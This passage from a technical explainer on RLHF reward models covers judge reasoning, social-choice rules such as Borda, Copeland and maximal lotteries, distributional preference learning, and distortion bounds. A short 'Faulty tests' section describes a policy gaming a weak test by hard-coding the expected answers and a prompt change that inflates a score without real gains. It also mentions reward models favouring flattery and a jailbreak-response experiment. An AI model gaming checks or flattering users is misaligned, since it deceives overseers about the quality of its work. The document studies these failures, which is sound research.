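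That experiment is also the most direct test of whether written reasoning makes a reward model safer to optimise. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often at every size than those that answered straight away. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, training with the judges that answered straight away produced the better policy. At their peaks, these policies were ahead by an average of 126 Elo points, so the gold judge would prefer their stories about 67 per cent of the time. They then lost an average of 60 points by the end of training, compared with 130 for the policies trained with reasoning judges.

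This doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, the direct ones by cloning correct verdicts and the reasoning ones by reinforcement learning. The gold judge answered directly too, so its verdicts may have been more like those of the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the direct judges' policies 42 times, which is too close to half to settle the question.

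Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that rewarding a reasoning judge only for its verdict can also reward bad reasoning. Bad reasoning rarely gets a difficult sum right, but a judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing. When they compared judges' written critiques with human ones, they found flawed critiques behind 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44 per cent of those of a smaller specialised judge. Rewarding judges for making the same main points as a human critic improved both their critiques and their verdicts. This method requires annotators to write down their reasons as well as choose a response.

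### Faulty tests

People use "reward hacking" both for exploiting a model of human choice and for exploiting a faulty automatic test. Suppose a policy has to write a program that sorts lists, and the test tries only three. The policy can pass by hard-coding the three answers. Nobody needs to survey annotators to know this is wrong, because sorting has an agreed definition. A programmer can read the test, see the gap and add random lists.

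*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a similar case from Wahi (2026), which involved searching over prompts without training a model. One change to a prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

A reward model is not based on any such definition. If a policy writes answers that are too long, the developer needs more comparisons to find out how long people want them to be, and the preferred length may differ from question to question. A policy can also learn bad behaviour from an accurate reward model. If annotators prefer flattery, an accurate model of their choices will score flattery highly, and a larger network or fresh comparisons will only make it predict those choices more accurately.

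A rubric applied by a language model can go wrong in both ways. The rubric for the ibuprofen question may omit the warning about kidneys, an error that anyone who reads the rubric can correct. Or the rubric may require the warning, but the model may give full marks to an answer that mentions kidneys without stating the danger.

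## What a single reward model does with disagreement

Most of the problems so far would arise even if one person made all the comparisons. In practice, many annotators make them, and developers usually pool the records before fitting, so the reward model receives a prompt and two responses but not the identity of the person who chose between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not given to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions she was following, and whatever made her misread an answer on one occasion and not on another. It also includes the random noise in Thurstone's model.

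Let *u*(*y*, *c*) be the value of response *y* in context *c*. If people always pick the response they value more, the pooled data contain only the win rate *W*(*y*, *y*′), the share of contexts in which *u*(*y*, *c*) > *u*(*y*′, *c*), counting a tie as half. The reward model has to give *y* the same score in every context. When *c* is the annotator's identity, each comparison is a vote by a random member of the group, and fitting the scores is a way of counting the votes.

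### The voting rule inside the fit

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda promoted an election rule in which every voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for each rival placed below it. The same score can be written as an average win rate:

Borda(*y*) = average over *y*′ of *W*(*y*, *y*′).

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in exactly this order if the developer knows every win rate and the network can give each response its own score. The result also assumes that the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, and counts a response paired with itself as a tie. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

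Write σ for σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)), the predicted probability that *y* wins. As an earlier section showed, each win pushes *r*(*y*) up by 1 − σ and each loss pushes it down by σ. Since *y* wins a share *W* of the time, the average push is

*W*(1 − σ) − (1 − *W*)σ = *W* − σ.

The scores settle when the pushes on each response balance across all its rivals. At the best fit, therefore,

average over *y*′ of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)) = average over *y*′ of *W*(*y*, *y*′) = Borda(*y*).

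Let *f*(*t*) be the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*y*′)) over *y*′. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with *t* because σ does. The balance equation gives *f*(*r*(*y*)) = Borda(*y*), so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If a response wins all its comparisons, no finite score fits the data best, so developers add a small penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores learned with this penalty still rank responses by Borda count, provided annotators see every pair equally often.

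According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published the balance equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. They all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. Lowell Anderson and colleagues published the ranking result in roughly the form above in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

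Optimisation therefore favours responses with higher Borda scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's policy also follows the Borda count, even though DPO doesn't train a separate reward model.

### Information that a minority needs

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

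Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 from seeing the grant information and 20 per cent gain 10. Showing it gives users an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But only 20 per cent of users choose it, so its fitted score is 1.39 lower than the score for leaving it out, since log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the base policy mentions the grant half the time, optimisation with β = 5 reduces that to about one answer in a thousand.

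A user who would lose 1 and a user who would gain 10 each supply one click, so the difference between them never enters the data. More of it enters if users choose less reliably, because people with little at stake then make more mistakes than people with a lot at stake. If every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η, the win rate for the grant information is 0.8σ(−η) + 0.2σ(10η):

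| How reliably users choose | Share choosing the grant information | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 20% | −1.39 |
| η = 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| η = 0.5 | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| η = 0.1 | 52.6% | 0.11 |

In the last row, dividing the gap by η gives 1.05, which is close to the true average of 1.2. The logistic curve is almost straight near the middle, so a gain of 10 moves a user's choices about nine times as far from an even split as a loss of 1 does. When users almost always choose the option they prefer, the curve flattens and the gain and the loss count almost equally. Careless users therefore give a fairer result here, although the developer would need far more comparisons to measure a win rate so close to half.

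### A majority's favourite in second place

Suppose three annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

Under Borda's rule A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, or win rates of 60, 70 and 20 per cent. B comes first because all five annotators prefer it to C. With A's score fixed at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit scores B at 0.31 and C at −1.24. It predicts that annotators will choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of them would. Optimisation with β = 5 from a uniform base policy produces B 82 per cent of the time and A nearly all the rest.

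This result may be reasonable, since two annotators in five put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those with the support of a narrow majority. They also repeat the common complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer may well want broadly acceptable answers for medical advice but not for poems.

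The fit is harder to defend when majority preference and average utility give the same ranking and the fit gives a different one. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct such a case with three new options. A has a utility of 10 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest, B has a utility of 3 for 90 per cent and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the option with the higher average. But B beats C 90 per cent of the time, which brings its overall win rate to 65 per cent. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, so the fit ranks B first and A second.

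### When the order matches average utility

The fitted order does match the order of average utility under one condition. Each response's value is its average over all contexts plus a remainder that depends on the context. The remainders must be independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, which must also make close contests possible. Of two responses, the one with the higher average then beats the other more than half the time, and it beats any third response at least as often as the other does. It therefore has the higher Borda score.

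The grant example violates this condition because the value of the information varies enormously between users, while the value of leaving it out is 0 for all of them. The condition also fails when one taste affects many answers. An annotator who likes long answers tends to like all of them, so the remainders for long answers rise and fall together.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive a formula showing that the Borda score measures a response's average percentile among all the responses, taken over contexts, rather than its utility. A student who can't afford college without a grant may rank information about grants above everything else the chatbot could write, but its percentile can't rise any further, however much the money matters to her. The same limit stops a few people with very intense preferences from deciding everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the most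 extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Numerical ratings would avoid the problem if annotators could report their utilities on a common scale, since fitting scores to those reports by least squares gives the average utility. But annotators use rating scales differently from one another, as noted in the first section, so the average would partly reflect which annotators tend to give high marks.

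No method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one town, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. In both towns, exactly half the people choose B. Because the data are the same, any method must rank A and B the same way in both towns, and will be wrong in at least one.

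Halpern and colleagues point out that noise in people's choices removes the difficulty only if the curve that turns values into choice probabilities is a straight line. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the error can be arbitrarily large with only two annotators who both follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the first practically always picks A over B, and the second picks A 40 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is 70 per cent, and the fitted gap between A and B is 0.85. If A is worth 10 more than B to the first annotator, the true average gap is 4.8. If A is worth 100 more, the true average gap is 49.8, but the comparisons look the same. The next section covers how much average utility a developer can lose this way.

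### What more questions would reveal

A developer who can't extract the answer from pooled clicks can collect something else. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, start from the fact that an even split between two responses can arise in quite different ways:

| Cause of the even split | One annotator, asked twice, changes her answer | Two annotators disagree | Annotators abstain when allowed to |
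|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the interface demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Pooled either/or choices look the same in all three cases. Asking the same annotators again identifies the second case, and letting them abstain identifies the third. To measure lasting disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues score a choice of one response as +1 and the other as −1, then compute the variance of the annotators' average scores. They prove that this variance is twice the difference between the second and first percentages in each row, so it is 1 for the firm split and 0 for the other two cases.

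Each case calls for a different response from the developer. More labels will average out random choices. Firm disagreement is a reason to give different users different answers, and a lack of preference is a reason to ask a better question. So far, Saravanan and colleagues have tested their method only on artificial data they generated to match the theory, with 512 pooled judgements per question and up to 64 repeats, far more than developers usually collect. An annotator may also remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make a guess look like a firm preference.

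Asking each person about two pairs can help as well. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones. If each judges one pair, long answers win half the time, just as they would if nobody cared about length. If each judges two pairs, anyone who picks the long answer in the first also picks it in the second, whereas indifferent annotators would repeat that choice half the time. Halpern and colleagues report two theoretical studies, by Chidambaram and others and by Ge and others, that assume people's values depend on known features of the responses. The studies find that, under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how tastes vary across the population.

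A developer who knows how preferences vary among users can pursue aims other than the highest average. For example, he may prefer an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, and he cannot tell from single comparisons which has the broader appeal.

Choices of the best of three responses can reveal whether a person's values for different responses rise and fall together, which pairwise choices can miss. When the commuter chooses between any two of the car and the two buses, she picks each half the time, whether her feelings about the buses vary together or independently. When she is offered all three, she takes the car on half of her days if those feelings vary together, but on only a third if they are independent. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that best-of-three choices identify essentially the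 whole pattern of values under suitable conditions. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise reports that hidden differences between groups are a reason to collect three-way or otherwise richer feedback.

Halpern and colleagues list response times as another possible source, and Xing found them informative when people compared things by eye. For example, a student who needs a grant may click at once, while a richer student who only mildly prefers other content hesitates.

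All these methods still need an assumption that makes one person's utilities comparable with another's. If users in the grant example always choose what they value more, the developer can learn by asking them twice that a minority consistently wants the information, but not that its members gain 10 from it. He could assume that everyone has the same η, so that people who always choose the same way must care a great deal. He would then overestimate how much careful people with mild preferences care.

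### The choice of rivals

A Borda score is an average over rivals, so it depends on which rivals the developer includes. Take again the five annotators, three of whom rank A, B, C and two of whom rank B, C, A. The near-copies in this table are paraphrases that annotators can't tell from the original, so they pick each version half the time:

| Responses in the data | A's win rate | B's win rate | Higher score |
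|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | A |
| A, B and C | 60% | 70% | B |
| A, B, C and two near-copies of C | 60% | 85% | B |
| A, B, C and three near-copies of A | 54% | 52% | A |

Including C reverses the order of A and B, even though no annotator ranks C first. Adding three paraphrases of A reverses the order again. The annotators' preferences do not change between rows.

Language models generate most of the responses that annotators compare, and near-copies are common among them. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings of each idea in the data then depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as on what people want. Developers can easily find and merge exact copies but have more difficulty with paraphrases.

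Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies, and propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss for each pair is then multiplied by the weights of both responses. In a simple example, the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners:

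| Position of the response | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. With equal weights, adding the copy would raise their share from a third to a half. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted win rate, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that a copy changes the scores by less than any chosen amount if it is close enough to the original. This keeps copies of C from increasing B's lead, but C itself can still put B ahead of A.

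The experimenters tried both the standard fit and the weighted fit on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest average score to answers about romance, but after the experimenters added near-copies to the data, it gave the highest score to answers about art. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the copies.

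The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't establish how often it does in practice, and that real answers to such a prompt may not divide so neatly by topic. To use the weights, a developer also has to decide which responses count as close, usually by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring distances between the lists. The proof assumes that people value nearby responses similarly, but two answers about ibuprofen that differ only in the word "not" might be close by such a measure, and annotators would value them very differently.

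### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context without knowing what it is. In distributional preference learning (DPL), the network gives each response a distribution of possible values instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for a bell curve. If an annotator prefers *y* to *y*′, the loss is

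−log Φ((μ(*y*) − μ(*y*′)) / √(*s*(*y*)² + *s*(*y*′)²)).

This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each response. The other version, called categorical, gives each response a probability distribution over ten evenly spaced values. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a value drawn for *y* exceeds one drawn for *y*′, with ties counted as half.

An artificial test shows what the extra output can add. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and options above it were worth either double their number or nothing, with equal probability. Option 0.9 was therefore worth 0.9 on average but had the same Borda score as option 0.4. The standard fit closely followed the Borda scores. DPL gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread, from which a developer could tell that something unrecorded was affecting people's choices.

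For a whole data set, the corresponding measure is the explained variance, *r*². It is the variance of the responses' mean values, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each response's distribution. A lower *r*² suggests that hidden context accounts for more of the variation.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. At first, the reward models could tell from the prompt which standard applied. The experimenters therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the standard became truly hidden. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters gave these values of *r*²:

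| Training data | Mean and standard deviation | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of DPL detected the mixture. But a value of 0.53 occurs with mixed standards in one column and with a single standard in the other, so a developer couldn't interpret it without a comparable data set known to have one standard.

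Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested whether DPL could make a reward model less likely to favour harmful answers. They used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. Besides ranking responses by their mean value, they tried a risk-averse ranking by the first percentile, a value that the response falls below only 1 per cent of the time according to its distribution:

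| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
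| Same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model preferred the harmful response about half as often as the standard model trained on the same data, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The improvement came entirely from the risk-averse ranking, since both versions of DPL did worse than the standard model when they ranked by the mean. A harmful answer that follows the user's request is good for helpfulness but bad for harmlessness, so its predicted scores have a wide spread and a low first percentile.

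This test is small and old. The fall from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent amounts to 22 pairs, and the harmful responses came from 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenters also did not train a policy on the new scores, and such training might produce harmful responses to which the network mistakenly gives a narrow spread.

It is also uncertain what the spread measures. The loss treats the values of the two responses as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both by the same standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL estimates the true distribution accurately. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies a related method, does not assume that a scale fitted to comparisons recovers the noise in people's judgements. It finds that differences in response length can affect the scale even when the strength of preference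 stays the same.

Even with an accurate spread, the developer still has to decide whose preferences to follow. Ranking by a low percentile makes sense when the people who dislike a response have noticed a real danger. But in the grant example, including the information is worth −1 at the first percentile and leaving it out is worth 0, so a risk-averse reward model would still rank leaving it out higher, even for the students who need it.

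## Other ways of combining conflicting preferences

A developer who pools comparisons and fits one score per response applies Borda's rule, one of many rules for combining preferences. Voting theorists judge a rule by stating what it should do and looking for cases where it fails. We can test reward models the same way, by checking whether their rankings agree with unanimous and majority preferences and whether they produce high average utility.

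### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some reasonable requirements for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking contradict each other. Suppose a rule must work for any set of rankings, place X above Y whenever everyone does, and order X and Y using only how each person orders those two. The only rules that qualify copy the ranking of one fixed person, whom Arrow called a dictator.

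A Bradley–Terry fit that gives each response its own score follows a group's preference when it is unanimous and has no dictator, so it must break the remaining requirement. In the last section's example, adding answer C to the data moved B ahead of A, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, conclude that developers choose which requirements to give up when they choose a loss function.

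Arrow's theorem allows some rules to be better than others, and a good rule may still exist for the disagreements people actually have. For example, if annotators disagree only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal length, majority votes give a consistent ranking. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to a developer who knows how much each answer is worth to each person on a common scale. And a chatbot needs a probability for each answer rather than a ranking, which allows some solutions that Arrow's framework excludes.

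### An answer everybody likes less

Unanimity is the weakest of these requirements, but a reward model that has to score responses by their features can fail to meet it. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and others proved this in 2024 for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network.

Suppose the reward model sees two features of an answer about ibuprofen, its length and how prominent its warning is on a scale from 0 to 1. Seventy per cent of annotators add the length in hundreds of words to the prominence of the warning and pick the answer with the higher total. The other 30 per cent always pick the shorter answer. The developer compares A, B and C with each other equally often, and compares C with D a tenth as often as each of those pairs. The best fit gives 0.52 points per hundred words and 0.11 for a fully prominent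 warning:

| Answer | Words | Prominence of warning | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1 | 1.66 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 1.14 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0.52 |
| D | 90 | 0.2 | 0.49 |

Every annotator prefers D to C. The majority likes its warning, and the minority likes its brevity. The reward model nevertheless scores C higher.

Training would raise D's score if it could do so separately, but it can only change the weights for length and warnings, which also affect the scores of A, B and C. Most comparisons are between answers of very different lengths, and in these the majority's choices favour longer answers. C and D differ so little that only very large weights could put D well ahead. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that disagreement keeps the weights small, because a large gap between two answers adds a heavy loss whenever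 an annotator chooses the lower-scoring one. With the weights limited in this way, training sets them mainly to fit the comparisons that affect the loss most.

Comparing C with D more often would solve the problem in this example, but more complete data is not always enough. Ge and his co-authors' proof applies even when every annotator judges every pair. A more flexible reward model is not always enough either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer of fixed width and a limit on its parameters.

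They also found a fix that keeps the usual kind of training. Under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum reward follows unanimous preferences if the differences between the compared responses are all equally large and spread evenly across all directions of the feature space. A developer might approximate such data by choosing or reweighting pairs. Ge and his co-authors instead proposed a voting rule that allows only rankings that agree with every unanimous preference, and favours responses that win many majority votes. An and colleagues point out that this rule is not differentiable, so the usual training methods cannot optimise it directly.

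These failures matter less for ordinary comparisons because large groups of annotators seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model could then score an answer higher than another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic. The proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in a large network that also learns its own features.

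### Respecting majorities

In the last section, three annotators ranked three answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. A beat each rival by three votes to two, but the fitted reward model ranked B first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports a more favourable result by Xiao and others (2025), who found that if a single annotator labels each pair, RLHF follows majority preferences and chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one.

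Having one label per pair makes a difference because every win rate in the data is then 0 or 100 per cent, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beat. A response that beat them all must come first. But each "majority" in such data is one person, who may disagree with most people. If the developer draws an annotator at random from the five for each pair, A beats both rivals 36 per cent of the time and B beats both 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The fit therefore picks A, the true majority's favourite, only about a third of the time.

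Developers can match the population's majority preferences more closely by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues report that many well-known projects do this, treating the minority's labels as noise. This changes the voting rule behind the fit to Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

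Majority-voted labels discard the size of each majority, so a response that wins 51 per cent of the votes against a rival gets as much credit as one that wins 99 per cent. The minority has even less influence than under Borda's rule. For example, 20 per cent of users want to read about the Pell Grant, but the labels would be the same if nobody did.

An and her co-authors designed a loss function meant to follow Copeland's rule without a separate vote on each pair. The loss levels off once one score is clearly ahead, so overwhelming victories earn little extra credit. They have tested it only in artificial experiments so far. Their proof that the scores match Copeland's count takes the winner of each contest from the fitted scores, and that winner may not be the one the annotators chose.

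### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes no response beats all the others by majority vote. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same reward, as it did for the single annotator whose choices formed a cycle. Optimisation therefore leaves the base policy unchanged. If the base policy wrote A 80 per cent of the time, the optimised policy does too, although most annotators prefer C to A.

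A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers instead of scores. Germain Kreweras introduced it, and Peter Fishburn later developed it. We compare two lotteries by drawing an answer from each and asking a random annotator which she prefers. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats more than half the time. In the cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third. Any other split loses to always giving some single answer. For example, if A has a probability of one half and B and C have a quarter each, always answering C wins 54 per cent of the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it.

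Munos and others proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this idea to a language model. The developer trains a network to read a prompt with two responses and predict how often people prefer one to the other. The policy then plays against versions of itself, and training makes winning responses more probable. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time. A KL penalty can keep both players close to the base policy.

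The developer loses predictability, since two users who ask the same question may get different replies. The lottery can also respond strangely to new votes. Suppose the share of annotators who prefer A to B rises from 67 to 70 per cent and nothing else changes. The probability of A falls from 33 to 31 per cent, that of B also falls to 31 per cent, and that of C rises to 38 per cent. A appears less often despite gaining support because B, the only answer that beats C, has become weaker.

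The method also takes more computation. A reward model can score sixteen responses by reading each one once, whereas comparing every response with every other means reading 120 pairs. The method also gives the developer no score to reuse for filtering data or training another model. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of a response can affect the outcome, however similar they are, although exact copies do not.

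Dong and colleagues argue that cycles also make it risky to give a reward model more detailed features. If the features don't distinguish two answers, the model gives both the same score, which loses information but can hide a cycle. More detailed features can distinguish all three answers in the cycle, but the model then cannot fit all the preferences between them. On three real data sets, the total loss was often lowest with a moderate number of features. However, a network can ignore extra features, so with unlimited data and training its best possible fit can't get worse. The finding therefore seems to show a risk in how reward models are trained and restricted in practice, rather than a reason to prefer less detailed features.

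### How much average utility a method can lose

Respecting majorities is different from serving people well on average, as the grant example showed. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. It divides the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the achievable average utility.

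The analysis puts all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness η. If each user judges only one pair, some loss of average utility is unavoidable, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, suppose η = 5 and one user in a hundred values answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and each of the other answers at 0.004. A's average utility is 0.01, about two and a half times that of any other answer. But every win rate is almost exactly 50 per cent, because the few users who strongly prefer A offset the many who slightly prefer something else. A small adjustment to the utilities makes the rates exactly equal. No method can then identify A from the data, and if there are many answers, any method will rarely pick A by chance.

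In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The Borda winner, which RLHF chooses when there is no KL penalty, has a distortion of at most *D*²:

| η | No method can guarantee less than | RLHF without a penalty is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse as users choose more reliably, for the same reason as in the grant example. When η is large, RLHF's true distortion lies between about η and the upper limit in the table. The same figures apply to Chatbot Arena, which fits the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes on language models. Gölz and his co-authors warn that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another on the list, and that showing new and highly ranked models more often may increase the error.

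Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, *D*. Let *U*(π) be the average utility of the policy it produces, and *U*(π\*) that of the best policy within the same KL limit. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve ensures that

P(π preferred to π\*) − ½ ≤ η(*U*(π)/4 − *kU*(π\*)), with *k* = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

No permitted policy beats π more than half the time, and π\* is a permitted policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The right-hand side is therefore also at least zero, so *U*(π\*)/*U*(π) is at most 1/(4*k*), or *D*. The argument works for any base policy and any pairs the annotators saw.

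### Why RLHF can do exponentially worse

RLHF has no such protection once a KL limit applies. Suppose η = 10. Of every 5,000 users, 4,999 value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The remaining user values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, perhaps because a stronger model wrote most of the responses in the data. The base policy almost never writes C, and writes A and B equally often.

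A and B both nearly always lose to C, but B beats C in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and A in only 2.2. If the data contain very few comparisons between A and B, the reward model scores B above A. The KL limit lets the policy drop either A or B but not learn to write C, so after RLHF the policy writes B nearly all the time. The policy's average utility is 0.0002, while writing A would have given 0.1, 500 times as much. With η = 5 and a minority of 3 per cent, the same construction gives a ratio of only 6.5. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning would choose A in this example, since 73 per cent of users prefer A to B in direct comparisons.

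Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF against this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026). They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparisons and that of the base policy. They measure the mismatch by a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. In the regime they treat as representative, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to η times this bound. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible order.

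Their result is compatible with that of Gölz and colleagues because two assumptions differ. Oko and colleagues clip the rewards, replacing any value beyond a set limit with the limit, and assume the mismatch is bounded. Gölz and colleagues use unclipped rewards and allow any mismatch. In the example with η = 10, A makes up half of the base policy's responses but less than one in 20,000 of those in the data, so the logarithm of the ratio between these shares is over 9. Gölz and colleagues had left open what happens when the two distributions match.

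The defence therefore applies best when annotators compare responses that the base policy wrote, as they did for InstructGPT, and less well when a developer reuses comparisons of other models' responses. Even if the compared responses match the base policy perfectly, a distortion of order η could be several times the η/2 that Nash learning guarantees. Both results describe worst cases, and neither shows how much utility users of a real chatbot lose.

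### The sign estimator

To do better than the worst case, a developer has to assume something about how preferences vary. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that they vary symmetrically, so that for every user who values an answer at some amount above the average, another values it at the same amount below.

If two answers have the same average utility, this symmetry makes each win half the time. Raising one answer's average utility raises its win rate, so a majority prefers the answer with the higher average. The sign estimator chooses the scores that agree with as many of the recorded choices as possible, regardless of how far apart the scores are. If the network can produce any ranking, this is Kemeny's voting rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices.

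The standard fit can be wrong even when tastes are symmetric. Aouad and his co-authors show that, when rewards are weighted sums of normally distributed features, the fit produces a weighted average of people's preferences in which the most decisive people get the least weight, because their choices vary least. Someone who picks the same side 99 per cent of the time has a choice variance of about 0.01, against 0.24 for someone who does so 60 per cent of the time.

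They tested the sign estimator on simulated users modelled on real people, without making the users' tastes symmetric. The angle between the learned preferences and the true average preferences fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The estimator also did well against methods that track each person's choices. However, its error shrinks slowly, on the order of *n*^(−1/3) for *n* comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

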